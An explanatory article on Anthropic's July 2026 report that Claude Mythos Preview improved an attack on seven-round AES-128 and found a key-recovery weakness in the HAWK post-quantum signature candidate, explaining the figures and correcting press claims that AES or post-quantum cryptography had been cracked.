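# How the press reported, and the public misread, Claude Mythos's attacks on AES and HAWK

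## What did Anthropic publish on 28 July 2026?

On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, a post announcing two results in cryptanalysis, the study of weaknesses in methods of encryption and digital signature. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had produced a faster attack on a weakened research version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher. It had also found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was then a candidate for a US standard and protected no real data. Some journalists wrote that an AI had cracked encryption and that banks and blockchains were in danger. Others stressed that the results affected nothing in use, and some readers dismissed them altogether. Much of the disagreement depends on a few technical words.

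### Ciphers, signatures and keys

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the secret key can read it. AES is a symmetric cipher, which means that the sender and receiver share one key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted it in 2001, and much of the world's data security now depends on it. AES-128, the version in the July results, uses a key of 128 bits, each a one or a zero. Its security comes from repeating a scrambling step, called a round, ten times. Each round swaps every byte of the message for another according to a fixed table, shuffles and mixes the bytes, and blends in material from the key.

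A digital signature lets a reader check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't hide the message. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key should be able to produce one. Browsers use signatures to confirm that a website is genuine before the encrypted traffic begins. An outsider who could compute the secret key from the public one (cryptographers call this key recovery) could sign anything in the owner's name.

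HAWK is a post-quantum signature scheme, which means it is designed to stay secure against quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most of the signature schemes now in use, and in 2022 NIST called for additional schemes that would resist it. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported that HAWK was one of nine candidates NIST moved to the third stage of that contest in May 2026. HAWK's designers also published HAWK-256, a small version intended as a challenge for researchers and not for actual use.

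### What cryptographers mean by an attack

In cryptanalysis, an attack is any method that beats the best one known, or that beats exhaustive search (trying every possible key in turn), even if nobody could ever carry it out. Full, ten-round AES has had attacks in this sense for years. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, one of the papers Anthropic released in July, Nasr and Carlini put the best of them at about two bits better than exhaustive search. That cuts the work of an infeasible search by a factor of about four, and it has not driven anyone away from AES.

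Cryptographers count such savings in bits. The number 2^64 is 64 twos multiplied together, or about 18 billion billion, and each extra bit doubles the work. A machine doing a billion steps a second would need almost 600 years for 2^64 steps and almost 1,200 for 2^65. A million such machines would finish 2^64 steps in about five hours, so a rich attacker might manage it. The same million machines would need some ten million billion years for 2^128 steps, one for each possible AES-128 key. Halving the exponent from 128 to 64 therefore divides the work by about 18 billion billion, rather than by two.

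"Break" is also ambiguous. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) describes some schemes as "broken only in a theoretical sense". Its example is a scheme whose designers claimed 128 bits of security, but which can be attacked in 2^90 operations. Such an attack disproves the claim and the scheme loses its standing, yet the million machines would still need about 39,000 years to carry it out. Most newspaper readers would take "break" to mean a practical break, which is an attack that someone could carry out against a system in use.

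Researchers also make generous assumptions about what an attacker can do. For a cipher like AES, they usually assume the attacker can choose messages, known as chosen plaintexts, have the owner of the secret key encrypt as many of them as the method requires, and study the results. An attack can therefore be impractical because it needs too much computing, too many chosen plaintexts, or both.

No known attack breaks the best ciphers at full strength, so cryptographers measure their progress on weakened versions, which for AES usually means versions with fewer rounds. This helps them estimate how much margin the full cipher has, and a technique that works on fewer rounds might one day work on all of them. But each added round makes attacks much harder. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best attacks before the July announcement took about 2^16 steps against five rounds, 2^40 against six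 and 2^100 against seven. The single machine above would finish the first in less than a thousandth of a second, the second in about 18 minutes and the third in 40 trillion years.

That third figure comes from a line of research in which "attack" is a routine term. In 2013 Derbez, Fouque and Jean, in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*, presented what they called "the best attack on 7 rounds of AES-128", with a complexity just under 2^100. Claude Mythos Preview made this attack faster.

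### The model and the material

Claude Mythos was already known for its work in software security. *Mythos-Class Frontier Models and PQC Migration* (2026), a preprint on the move to post-quantum cryptography, dates the model to April 2026 and credits it with reasoning about unknown vulnerabilities in software in real use. In late July Anthropic had still not released Mythos to the public, but selected companies had access. *Who Pays?*, a study of the cost of AI-powered cyberattacks by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Anthropic's report that large technology firms were using Mythos to work on software flaws.

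Some of those earlier flaws were in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use to encrypt data. They were programmers' mistakes in implementing sound mathematics, which a software update fixes. The July results concern the mathematics itself, where flaws are in principle more serious. As Fluri and colleagues point out, a break in an algorithm invalidates every system built on it at once, and replacing an algorithm embedded in hardware can take years.

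The post came from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, and the company published two papers to support it. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, sets out the HAWK attack, and a paper by Nasr and Carlini covers AES. All four work at Anthropic. The Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers post papers before formal publication, received the HAWK paper on 3 August. Anthropic also released a record of the model's reasoning, its "chain of thought", from the session in which it found the central idea of the AES attack.

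Anthropic also published code for both attacks, though outsiders can check the HAWK result more fully than the AES one. The HAWK program runs the attack from start to finish, ending by signing a message with the recovered key and checking the signature against the scheme's reference software. It works only on HAWK-256 and, according to The Hacker News, rejects any other input, including the larger versions that the designers proposed for real use. The AES attack would take far too long to run in full, so its code carries out the complete method on a miniature cipher of the same design with a 24-bit key, times separate pieces of the real attack, and estimates the total time from those measurements.

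### CryptanalysisBench

The last component, a test of how well AI models do cryptanalysis, was a joint project with outside academics. Fluri and colleagues had released it on 20 July, eight days before the announcement. Its eight authors come from ETH Zurich, Anthropic, the University of Haifa, TU Berlin and Tel Aviv University. Three are at Anthropic, including Nasr and Carlini. Orr Dunkelman, of Haifa and TU Berlin, had co-written one of the earlier attacks on seven-round AES.

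The benchmark has 191 tasks, each built around one scheme, and most of the schemes are losing entries from NIST's past competitions. A model receives the source code and has to write a program that defeats the scheme. The benchmark's software then runs the program against freshly generated secrets, so an argument that only looks right gets no credit. The first tier has 49 schemes for which researchers already knew practical attacks. One of them is SIKE, a post-quantum candidate that reached the fourth round of its competition before cryptographers broke it in an hour on a laptop. The second tier has 142 schemes with no known practical attack, and the models faced some of these both at full strength and in weakened versions. A separate challenge set contains well-known ciphers with rounds removed, including seven-round AES.

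Five models took the test: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. Each defeated between 32 and 42 of the 49 first-tier schemes, and Mythos 5 defeated the most. In the second tier, each defeated 6 to 12 schemes at full strength and 24 to 61 of the weakened variants. Some of these results were new, as far as the authors know. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found a way to recover the whole key of the encryption scheme SpoC, and an attack by Mythos 5 revealed an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI.

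Almost all the schemes in the second tier are candidates that never became standards, so "full strength" does not mean "in use". Fluri and colleagues treat the full-round versions of AES and the other ciphers in the challenge set as beyond current attacks. The weakened variants are an even rougher measure, because for many schemes Fluri and colleagues had a language model propose the weaker settings, which sometimes introduced accidental flaws that the tested models then exploited.

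There was also an early mix-up about the benchmark. On the evening of 28 July, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* that Anthropic had used it to test Mythos Preview and had found the HAWK and AES weaknesses. Anthropic presents the two attacks as the product of separate projects and the benchmark as a tool for others who want to continue the research. The published scores are also for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as an update to Mythos Preview, according to The Hacker News.

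### How the work was done

The public account of how the two attacks were made comes from Anthropic. For HAWK, one researcher ran several copies of the model together in a closed computing environment, with access to mathematical software and published papers. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the branch of mathematics behind HAWK. The copies reviewed the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy dropped the decisive idea too early as infeasible, a second pursued it, and after more messages both converged on it. According to Anthropic, the human contribution was project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in fees for using the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

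Straznickas and Weis are slightly more reserved in their paper. They say most of its mathematical discoveries were "AI-assisted" and describe their own part as mainly directing, organising and verifying.

The AES work started more slowly. The first runs ended with output stating that there was nothing easy to find in the most studied block cipher in existence. The researcher in charge wrote back that "the models tend to think it is impossible" and need a good deal of prompting. The model then rewrote the software that organised its search, and the new runs produced some ideas for attacking six rounds. The researcher asked for seven. Over the next three days the model generated several hundred million tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. It received only three more substantive prompts in that time, including one stating that "we want to find new attacks" and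 one rejecting a switch to a different cipher. After the central idea appeared, the model spent a few more days refining it, bringing the total to about a billion tokens. Anthropic estimates that the whole effort took about a week and, again, cost roughly $100,000.

The HAWK attack took 60 hours, the AES attack had encouragement as its main human input, and each cost about $100,000. The two are easy to confuse. The programmer Simon Willison combined them the same day in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which gave 60 hours and about $100,000 as the total and encouragement as the main human input.

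Anthropic's post is inconsistent about how independently the model worked. The introduction says it worked "mostly autonomously" on both results and "fully autonomously" on AES, but the later section on AES says "almost entirely autonomously". None of the prompts that Anthropic published contains a mathematical idea, which supports the claim of autonomy for the mathematics. But a person chose AES, chose seven rounds, held the model to that target and decided when a result was worth publishing. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a technical commentary from 30 July, also notes that the model did substantial work inside a system that researchers had built, but did not decide to study AES or to publish. It seems fair to say that the model had little human direction, but not that it had none.

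The $100,000 figures also leave out people's time, which was the most expensive part of the AES project. Nobody can run that attack, so somebody had to check the reasoning. Two researchers spent several hundred hours over nearly a month becoming confident that the method was correct. Anthropic concedes that they were not experts in cryptography, and they had to learn much of the field on the way. Nasr and Carlini supplemented the argument with a computer-checked proof of one key step and with experiments on smaller ciphers. They write that having humans mainly verify a model's output "feels uncomfortable".

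### Who knew beforehand, and what limits Anthropic stated

Researchers who find a security flaw usually tell the people responsible for the system before they tell the public. Anthropic sent the HAWK attack to the HAWK team in June and timed its notice to NIST's public mailing list to coincide with the post. It also shared advance copies with the US government and industry partners, discussed the implications with them, and consulted academics on whether the findings were valid. Straznickas and Weis thank the HAWK team for reviewing their paper, and especially for helping to credit earlier work that the attack builds on. The team had the most reason to look for a mistake in the result, but found none that saved the scheme. On 29 July, according to The Hacker News, the team confirmed the attack's effect and withdrew HAWK from NIST's process.

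Anthropic also stated the limits of the results plainly near the top of the post. In the fourth sentence of the five-sentence opening summary, it says that the advances "do not currently affect any production systems". It explains this most fully in the seventh paragraph of the introduction, which begins "To be clear". Anthropic writes there that neither result "has a practical impact on today’s computer systems" and that "no production software will have to change as a result". The reasons it gives are that HAWK was only a candidate, so nobody had deployed it, and that the other attack works on a reduced version of AES and "does not break the full cipher".

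Reporters had these sentences from the first day. Willison quoted one of them on 28 July, and Anthropic's only recorded edit to the post, on 29 July, updated an academic affiliation. Further down the post, the section on each result repeats that result's limits. The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, and the weakness does not extend to NIST's other post-quantum signature candidates. Anthropic calls the AES attack "completely impractical" because of the number of chosen plaintexts it assumes.

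## Was the AES that people use cracked?

No, AES-128 as people use it has ten rounds, and the July attack covers only seven. Even against seven rounds, the attack needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, which is more than anyone could ever collect. The 2013 attack needed the same number, but the new one cuts the computing from 2^99 steps to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, where a step is the work of one AES encryption. The abstract of Nasr and Carlini's paper already gave most of the figures needed to check the headlines that said AES had been cracked.

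Some commentary gives a single figure, 2^89, for the work the attack now requires. That is close to the bottom of the range and about a fifth of the top. The two ends come from different ways of counting, and Nasr and Carlini recommend the higher figure to "a reader who distrusts the finer bookkeeping".

### How far out of reach the attack is

AES encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, so 2^105 blocks come to about 6.5 × 10^32 bytes. If the key's owner had a billion machines, each encrypting a billion blocks a second, producing that much data would take about 1.3 million years, all without changing the key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* estimates that transferring the data at one terabyte a second would take roughly 20 trillion years. The attacker can't shorten the wait by buying computers, because only someone who holds the key can do the encrypting. In a mailing-list post, *Anthropic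 A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, the cryptographer Jon Callas (2026) wrote that this would not happen "in our space-time continuum".

The assumption that an attacker can choose the messages is generous too. Sun, List and Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks*, point out that choosing them is often impossible in practice, or would give the attacker away. When the attacker sees only random messages, their most efficient attack on seven rounds of AES needs 2^116.5 of them, almost 3,000 times as many as the July attack.

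The July result reduced only the computing time. On the same billion machines, the 2013 attack would need about 20,000 years of computing and the new one between 24 and about 100. The 1.3 million years needed to produce the data did not change, so the whole job shrinks from about 1,305,000 years to about 1,285,000, or by 1.5 per cent. Nasr and Carlini write in their paper that, because data remains the bottleneck, "the overall complexity of our attack has not improved".

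Anthropic described the speed-up as 200 to 800 times, which the New York Times overstated as 200 to 1,000. A speed-up of 200 to 800 times equals 7.6 to 9.6 bits, which accounts for the 8 to 10 bits between 2^99 and the new totals. A rich attacker might manage 2^64 steps, but reaching that from 2^99 would take a speed-up of about 34 billion times. After the July result, the attack would still have to take 40 to 180 million times less computing, and it needs as much data as before.

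Derbez and colleagues had also described a way to trade data for memory, which balances an attack's requirements more evenly. Nasr and Carlini produced a balanced version of their own attack, which gives a fairer idea of the overall progress. The times below again assume 10^18 encryptions or steps a second.

| Attack on seven rounds | Chosen plaintexts | Time to encrypt them | Computing steps | Time to compute |
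|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2^105 | 1.3 million years | 2^99 | 20,000 years |
| July 2026 | 2^105 | 1.3 million years | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | 24 to 100 years |
| 2013, balanced | 2^97 | 5,000 years | 2^99 | 20,000 years |
| July 2026, balanced | 2^96.1 | 2,700 years | 2^96.3 | 3,100 years |

Judged by the largest of its three requirements (data, computing and memory), the balanced version of the attack improves on its 2013 counterpart by 2.7 bits, or a factor of about 6.5. It would need to store about 10^30 bytes.

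### Whether the speed-up is real

Nobody can run either attack in full, so the speed-up has only been calculated, and it is reasonable to doubt that all of it would appear on real hardware. The usual convention in this research counts one encryption as 160 table lookups and leaves out much of the remaining work, which takes time on a real processor.

Nasr and Carlini tried to measure the difference by timing pieces of both attacks on one machine and scaling up. The newer attack was about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, though their count had predicted about 840. When they added their own programming improvements to the older attack, the gain fell to about 115 times, against a predicted 256. They attributed the shortfall partly to their test program, which leaves out one of the optimisations they had counted.

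The two attacks have both been run to completion only on the miniature cipher with a 24-bit key, where each recovered all 50 of the keys it was tried on. The new attack made 64 times fewer table lookups but was only about 18 times faster, taking 38 seconds a key against 680 for the older attack with the same programming improvements. It also took longer to build its table beforehand, 27 minutes against 14.

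In a further test on real seven-round AES, the program recovered all 50 keys it was tested on. However, the researchers supplied the one table entry that would match and the rare pair of messages that a real attacker would have to find among the 2^105. The test is good evidence that the parts of the method work together, but it doesn't show how long the attack would take.

An estimate of a hundredfold gain or more therefore looks fairly safe, but 800 is probably too high. Derbez and Jean, two of the three researchers behind the 2013 attack, commented on a draft of the paper, as did Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher. That doesn't mean they endorsed the result, but they were well placed to spot a mistake.

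Some support also came from a paper that four researchers in China and Singapore submitted to the Cryptology ePrint Archive on 29 July, one day after the announcement. *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also reduces the time and memory that the 2013 attack needs, by exploiting the same component of the cipher. The researchers are unlikely to have written it in a day, so two groups seem to have found room for improvement in the same place.

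### Earlier attacks on seven rounds

The record for attacks on AES-128 has stood at seven rounds for a quarter of a century. Anthropic's post says that the model "found a way to break one such weaker version" of AES, which a reader could take to mean that nobody had done so before. Sun and colleagues' list of the best attacks, presented at a conference in August 2026, includes a seven-round attack from 2000. That attack needs almost every possible message block and is barely faster than trying all the keys. Nasr and Carlini evidently don't count it, since they credit the first seven-round attack faster than exhaustive search to a 2010 paper by Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir, with a complexity of 2^116.

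Derbez and colleagues cut that to 2^99 three years later, a gain of 17 bits, or a factor of about 130,000. Both figures are for balanced versions, so the gain should be compared with the 2.7-bit gain of July 2026. The human researchers' gain was much larger, and it did not put anyone's data at risk either. The new result is unusual because of its source and because the 2^99 figure had stood for 13 years.

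### The best attack on all ten rounds

The attack that saves about two bits on the full cipher dates from 2011, when *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger) showed how to recover an AES-128 key in 2^126.1 steps. On the billion machines, this would take about 2.9 trillion years, compared with 10.8 trillion for exhaustive search.

Unlike the July attack, the 2011 attack by Bogdanov and colleagues broke real, ten-round AES by the cryptographers' definition. They joked in their conference slides that AES-128 might need renaming "AES-126", but wrote in the paper that their attacks "do not threaten the practical use of AES in any way". The Register still ran the headline *AES crypto broken by 'groundbreaking' attack* (2011), though its article correctly gave the gain as up to five times, which fits AES with a 192-bit key. AES is still the standard fifteen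 years later.

Callas recalls another attack on the full cipher, which requires about 2^100 in both computation and data. He connects it with the 256-bit version of AES but says he doesn't remember the details. He is probably thinking of the related-key attacks, in which the attacker obtains messages encrypted under several keys that differ in ways the attacker has chosen. Properly designed systems prevent this by picking their keys at random. The biclique attack is the usual benchmark because it needs only one key.

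Later researchers have slightly reduced the biclique figure, but nobody appears to have published a substantially better single-key attack on the full cipher by early December 2026. Nasr and Carlini still cited bicliques as the best attack in July. In August, Sun and colleagues described the resources needed for their new attacks as "far from threatening full AES", and Bao and colleagues say much the same of theirs. The alarm at the end of November was about other systems. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the papers behind it dealt with post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to existing cryptography.

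### What would have justified the headline

"AES cracked" would have been accurate if someone had found an attack on all ten rounds that worked with practical amounts of computing, memory and data, under conditions that real systems allow. The natural proof would be to recover a randomly chosen key from an ordinary AES program. A lesser result could still have been serious news. An attack on ten rounds in 2^100 steps would be as impossible to carry out as the one on seven, but it would disprove the claim that AES-128 offers about 128 bits of security, and governments and companies would probably begin planning a replacement.

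In the same post, Anthropic reported a preliminary attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, which makes it far more practical than the one on AES. But it works on only 13 of LEA's 24 rounds, so it doesn't expose data that the full cipher protects.

A cipher's safety margin is the number of rounds it has beyond those that researchers can attack. For AES-128, the margin was three rounds before July and still is, leaving aside biclique attacks, which are so close to exhaustive search that lists of the best attacks often omit them. The versions with longer keys, AES-192 and AES-256, have 12 and 14 rounds, and the July attack does not apply to them. According to Sun and colleagues, the best attacks on either version reach nine rounds.

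The margin did shrink slightly in another sense, since attacking seven rounds now takes less work than before. Whether this matters depends on whether the new idea leads any further. Nasr and Carlini considered using it twice in the same attack, to remove another of the guesses an attacker must make, but concluded that this can't be done because the cipher mixes all the other unknown bytes together too thoroughly. A different use of the idea might still work on eight rounds, but nobody has published one, and the steep rise in work from six rounds to seven gives some sense of how much an extra round can add.

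The cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, thinks it may be more significant that Mythos found no stronger attack on AES, let alone one on the full cipher. That is mildly reassuring but weak evidence. The search lasted about a week, and in the prompts it published, Anthropic steered the model towards seven rounds, where an improvement was most likely, and never asked it to try all ten.

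## Was HAWK broken, and did post-quantum cryptography fall with it?

"Broken" is a much fairer word for HAWK than for AES. The July attack recovers secret keys for HAWK-256, the challenge version, in an afternoon. It also weakens the full-size versions so much that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement. But attacking those versions still takes more computation than anyone can manage in practice, and the attack does not work against the post-quantum schemes NIST has adopted.

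### How far HAWK's security fell

Anthropic puts the expected work of recovering a HAWK-256 key at 2^38, down from 2^64, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Straznickas and Weis tried the attack on two public keys made with HAWK's official software, and every run succeeded. According to The Hacker News, a run should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The program finds an equivalent key rather than the owner's exact original secret, but signatures made with the equivalent key pass as the owner's.

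HAWK's designers proposed two versions for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024. The attack reduces the estimated computation needed to break both, but Straznickas and Weis have not tried to run it even on HAWK-512, the smaller one.

| Version | Purpose | Cost before July | Cost after July | Reduction in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Challenge for researchers | 2^64 | 2^38 | 67 million times |
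| HAWK-512 | Real use | 2^150 | 2^108 | 4.4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | Real use | 2^288 | 2^182 | 8 × 10^31 times |

The work estimate for HAWK-256 is in a different unit from those for the larger versions. In the paper by Straznickas and Weis, the HAWK-256 figure of 2^38 comes from a rule of thumb that leaves out much of the work. A machine doing a billion simple steps a second would finish 2^38 of them in under five minutes, but the real attack takes hours on 96 cores. The estimates for the larger versions count gates, the elementary logical operations of a computer. Counted in gates, the hardest step against HAWK-256 takes about 2^52, so the gap between the challenge version and the real ones is smaller than it looks.

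An attack of 2^108 gates is still enormous. A billion machines, each working through a billion gates a second, would need about ten million years. But 2^108 is an upper bound, which Straznickas and Weis can prove the attack never exceeds. When they applied the estimation method HAWK's designers had used, they got about 2^81 gates for HAWK-512 and 2^146.5 for HAWK-1024. The billion machines would finish 2^81 gates in less than a month, and a million machines would need roughly 70 years. Both estimates ignore the work of moving data in and out of memory, which would be considerable, and no attacker has anything like a billion machines. HAWK-512 is therefore out of reach today, but by a much smaller margin than the upper bound implies.

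HAWK-512 already fails as a candidate standard. Even at NIST's lowest security level, breaking a scheme must take at least as much work as searching for an AES-128 key, which NIST estimates at about 2^143 gates. HAWK-512 had met that requirement by a small margin, but after July it fell far short.

### What halved

Anthropic wrote that the attack was "effectively cutting its key strength in half". The exponents in the table fell by less than half, by 28 per cent for HAWK-512, 37 per cent for HAWK-1024 and 41 per cent for HAWK-256. A reader could also take the phrase to mean that the attack halves the work, which would lower the key strength by only one bit.

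HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The usual attacks work on one block of dimensions at a time, and the computation they need grows exponentially with the block size. Straznickas and Weis roughly halve the block size, from 452 to 257 for HAWK-512 (57 per cent of the original) and from 940 to 513 for HAWK-1024 (55 per cent).

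The published totals fell by less because the two sides counted differently. An attacker has to solve many blocks. For HAWK-512, the designers multiplied the work needed to solve one block, 2^141, by 2^9, the fewest blocks an attacker could need to solve. Straznickas and Weis multiplied their figure of 2^86 per block by almost 2^22, the most their proof allows. When both sides use the same method, the exponent falls to close to half, from 150 to about 81 for HAWK-512 and from 288 to 146.5 for HAWK-1024.

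So "half" fairly describes the effect on the number of bits, although it doesn't match the figures that most reports printed beside it. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had already predicted that an attacker's knowledge of an additional symmetry of HAWK's lattice "would halve the number of security bits". Claude Mythos Preview found a way to get such a symmetry from the public key, which they hadn't known how to do.

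Anthropic says HAWK would need keys twice as large to be as secure as before. HAWK-1024 is roughly HAWK-512 with doubled keys, and its new security estimate of 2^146.5 is close to the 2^150 previously claimed for HAWK-512.

### From the post to the withdrawal

NIST discusses its candidates with outside cryptographers on a public mailing list, the pqc-forum. On Tuesday 28 July a researcher announced the attack there, crediting Claude Mythos Preview with finding it "with minimal technical guidance from people". Qtonic Quantum (2026), which sells cryptographic security assessments, gives the fullest account of the next day.

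By that account, a cryptographer replied within about five hours, independently confirming the result. The Hacker News, in a report dated 29 July, found no replies in the thread, perhaps because it looked before that one arrived. Five hours would have been long enough to run the HAWK-256 program once, but Qtonic Quantum doesn't specify whether the cryptographer did that or checked the mathematics. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026), an online commentary, found no public reproduction of the whole run by an outsider as of 8 August.

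The HAWK team settled the matter by withdrawing the scheme on the morning of Wednesday 29 July, about 17 hours after the post. Qtonic Quantum warns against treating those 17 hours as the time the team took to evaluate the attack, because the team had known about it since June.

The team gave two reasons, according to The Hacker News. It had confirmed that the attack about halves the block size needed to recover an equivalent key, and simple fixes, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive. HAWK's selling point was efficiency, since its signatures take up only 555 bytes and a simple processor can produce them quickly. This had also attracted blockchain developers. One participant in the thread had noted that a HAWK-1024 public key and signature are together about as large as those of ML-DSA-44, a version of a signature scheme NIST has already adopted. HAWK with doubled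 parameters would therefore have offered users little beyond an existing standard.

Qtonic Quantum infers that HAWK was "already marginal" before the attack. That seems too strong, because the comparison concerned the largest version and NIST had advanced the scheme in May partly because of its performance.

The discussion soon turned to how to check such results in future. Some participants wanted AI-assisted attacks to come with computer-checked proofs or working demonstrations on small versions of the scheme under attack. One warned that otherwise there would be more claims than people could ever agree on.

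NIST's official list of candidates, *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, last updated on 13 October, still includes HAWK among the nine, with a notice that "the submission team has withdrawn HAWK". When NIST posted its *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) on 14 May, it expected the round to last about two years, but HAWK remained in it for eleven weeks.

### HAWK's designers and the rival attacks

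Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's ten designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* that he doesn't consider it completely broken, since a secure version is possible, but it wouldn't be efficient enough. He said the team had deliberately pushed the design towards maximum efficiency and "went one step too far in comparison with the now standardised methods". He also said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Van Gent, whose 2025 paper supplied part of the attack, told the university that only one modest step had been missing.

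Events that summer support Ducas. On 25 June, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) proposed an attack that would have been far more damaging than Anthropic's. It was supposed to run in polynomial time, which means that its running time would grow so slowly with key size that larger keys would give little protection. The argument depended on four unproven assumptions, and the paper did not claim that HAWK was broken.

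Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, built the attack in two days with two AI models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports that it succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a tiny version of the scheme and in none of 51 on a version twice the size. With a success rate below one per cent on the smaller version, 51 failures prove little. Better evidence is that a quantity tied to the number of attempts needed rose about 360-fold between the two sizes, far faster than the attack paper's claim allowed. Saarinen traced the fault to one of the four assumptions and published his analysis on 5 July.

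A researcher working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 disclosed another, weaker attack in the mailing-list thread. The draft was dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic's post. Qtonic Quantum emphasizes this as a sign that the ability to find such attacks is spreading beyond one company, which is reasonable, although HAWK was by then an obvious target.

Two mathematicians in Bordeaux, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026), also had an attack ready, described in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, dated 30 July. For HAWK-512, their method needs blocks of at most 385 dimensions, compared with 257 for Anthropic's and 513 for the best earlier method with a proof. They write that Anthropic's attack performs better than theirs and that another announced on the mailing list, apparently the GPT-5.6 attack, performs about the same as theirs. Their method has the advantage of working on a wider class of lattices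 than HAWK's.

Leiden University's article says that a human reached "similar results" later that week, presumably meaning this paper. The difference between block sizes of 385 and 257 is substantial, since the work required grows exponentially with block size. But the Bordeaux paper suggests that HAWK would have lost much of its margin that summer without Anthropic's help.

Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, found a different kind of fault. According to its specification, HAWK provides some protections beyond preventing forgery, but Dao showed that an attacker can defeat them by registering a specially made public key. This doesn't help the attacker recover somebody else's key.

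Cong Ling, who co-wrote the June paper, was much more impressed by the AI than Ducas was. On 30 July he told the mailing list that this was "a historic moment in cryptology: AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". Saarinen is more measured and notes that the HAWK team knew most of the ingredients well. Ducas argues that the final step is often easier than finding the right direction, because by then the researcher knows where to go.

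### Whether other post-quantum schemes are affected

HAWK was the only one of the nine candidates that used lattices, and it had not been deployed. Some headlines still claimed that post-quantum cryptography itself had been cracked.

The more serious worry concerns the lattice-based schemes that NIST has already chosen: ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and two signature schemes, ML-DSA and Falcon. NIST has adopted ML-KEM and ML-DSA and is preparing a standard for Falcon under the name FN-DSA. HAWK is also lattice-based, but *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) had pointed out in May that it rests on different assumptions from ML-DSA and Falcon. HAWK disguises a highly regular lattice, and its security depends on nobody seeing through the disguise. The July attack exploits that lattice's regularity. Straznickas and Weis explain in an appendix why their construction does not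 transfer to Falcon, HAWK's closest relative among these schemes. The cryptographer Matthew Green agrees in his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026).

NIST had seen the risk in HAWK's novelty. In May, it reported that a primary challenge for the round was to better understand the "relatively novel security assumptions" behind HAWK and another candidate, SQIsign. It also noted that earlier attacks on similar problems "currently appear inapplicable" to the number system HAWK uses.

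None of this proves that the adopted schemes are safe. Green points out that public-key cryptography relies on a handful of mathematical problems, and too few people have studied them for anyone to be sure that no better attacks exist. He finds it particularly concerning that the HAWK attack came from using familiar tools more thoroughly, without fundamentally new mathematics. That is a reason to expect more results like it, but it isn't evidence against any other scheme.

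Two other results from the same weeks could easily have added to the alarm, and Saarinen examined both. In early August Daniel Simon published what he presented as a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to lattice cryptography. If it had worked, it could have threatened the adopted standards far more than anything Anthropic published. Three other researchers soon showed that it doesn't solve the problem.

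Saarinen's own AI-assisted experiments also recovered keys for five challenge versions of McEliece, an encryption scheme from a different family. One recovery took about six minutes on a laptop. But the method works only for particular settings and does not extend to Classic McEliece, the version that became an international standard in 2026.

Earlier candidates have failed more completely than HAWK. In July 2022 NIST chose four post-quantum algorithms to standardise and kept four others, including SIKE, for further study. The following month, an attack broke SIKE with an hour's computing. *Post-quantum encryption contender is taken out by single-core PC and 1 hour*, the report in Ars Technica, described it as completely broken. The attack worked against a version of SIKE intended for real use, which nobody has managed with HAWK. The four chosen algorithms were unaffected because they didn't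 depend on the mathematics that had failed.

Greg Wetmore, of the security company Entrust, therefore read the withdrawal as good news, arguing in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) that the evaluation process worked. Entrust has an interest in customers continuing their move to post-quantum methods, but his point holds for deployment, since the flaw came to light before anyone relied on HAWK. The review itself looks weaker, because HAWK had been public since 2022 and had passed two rounds, and NIST promoted it only weeks before Anthropic told the team about the attack.

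### Reports that went out of date

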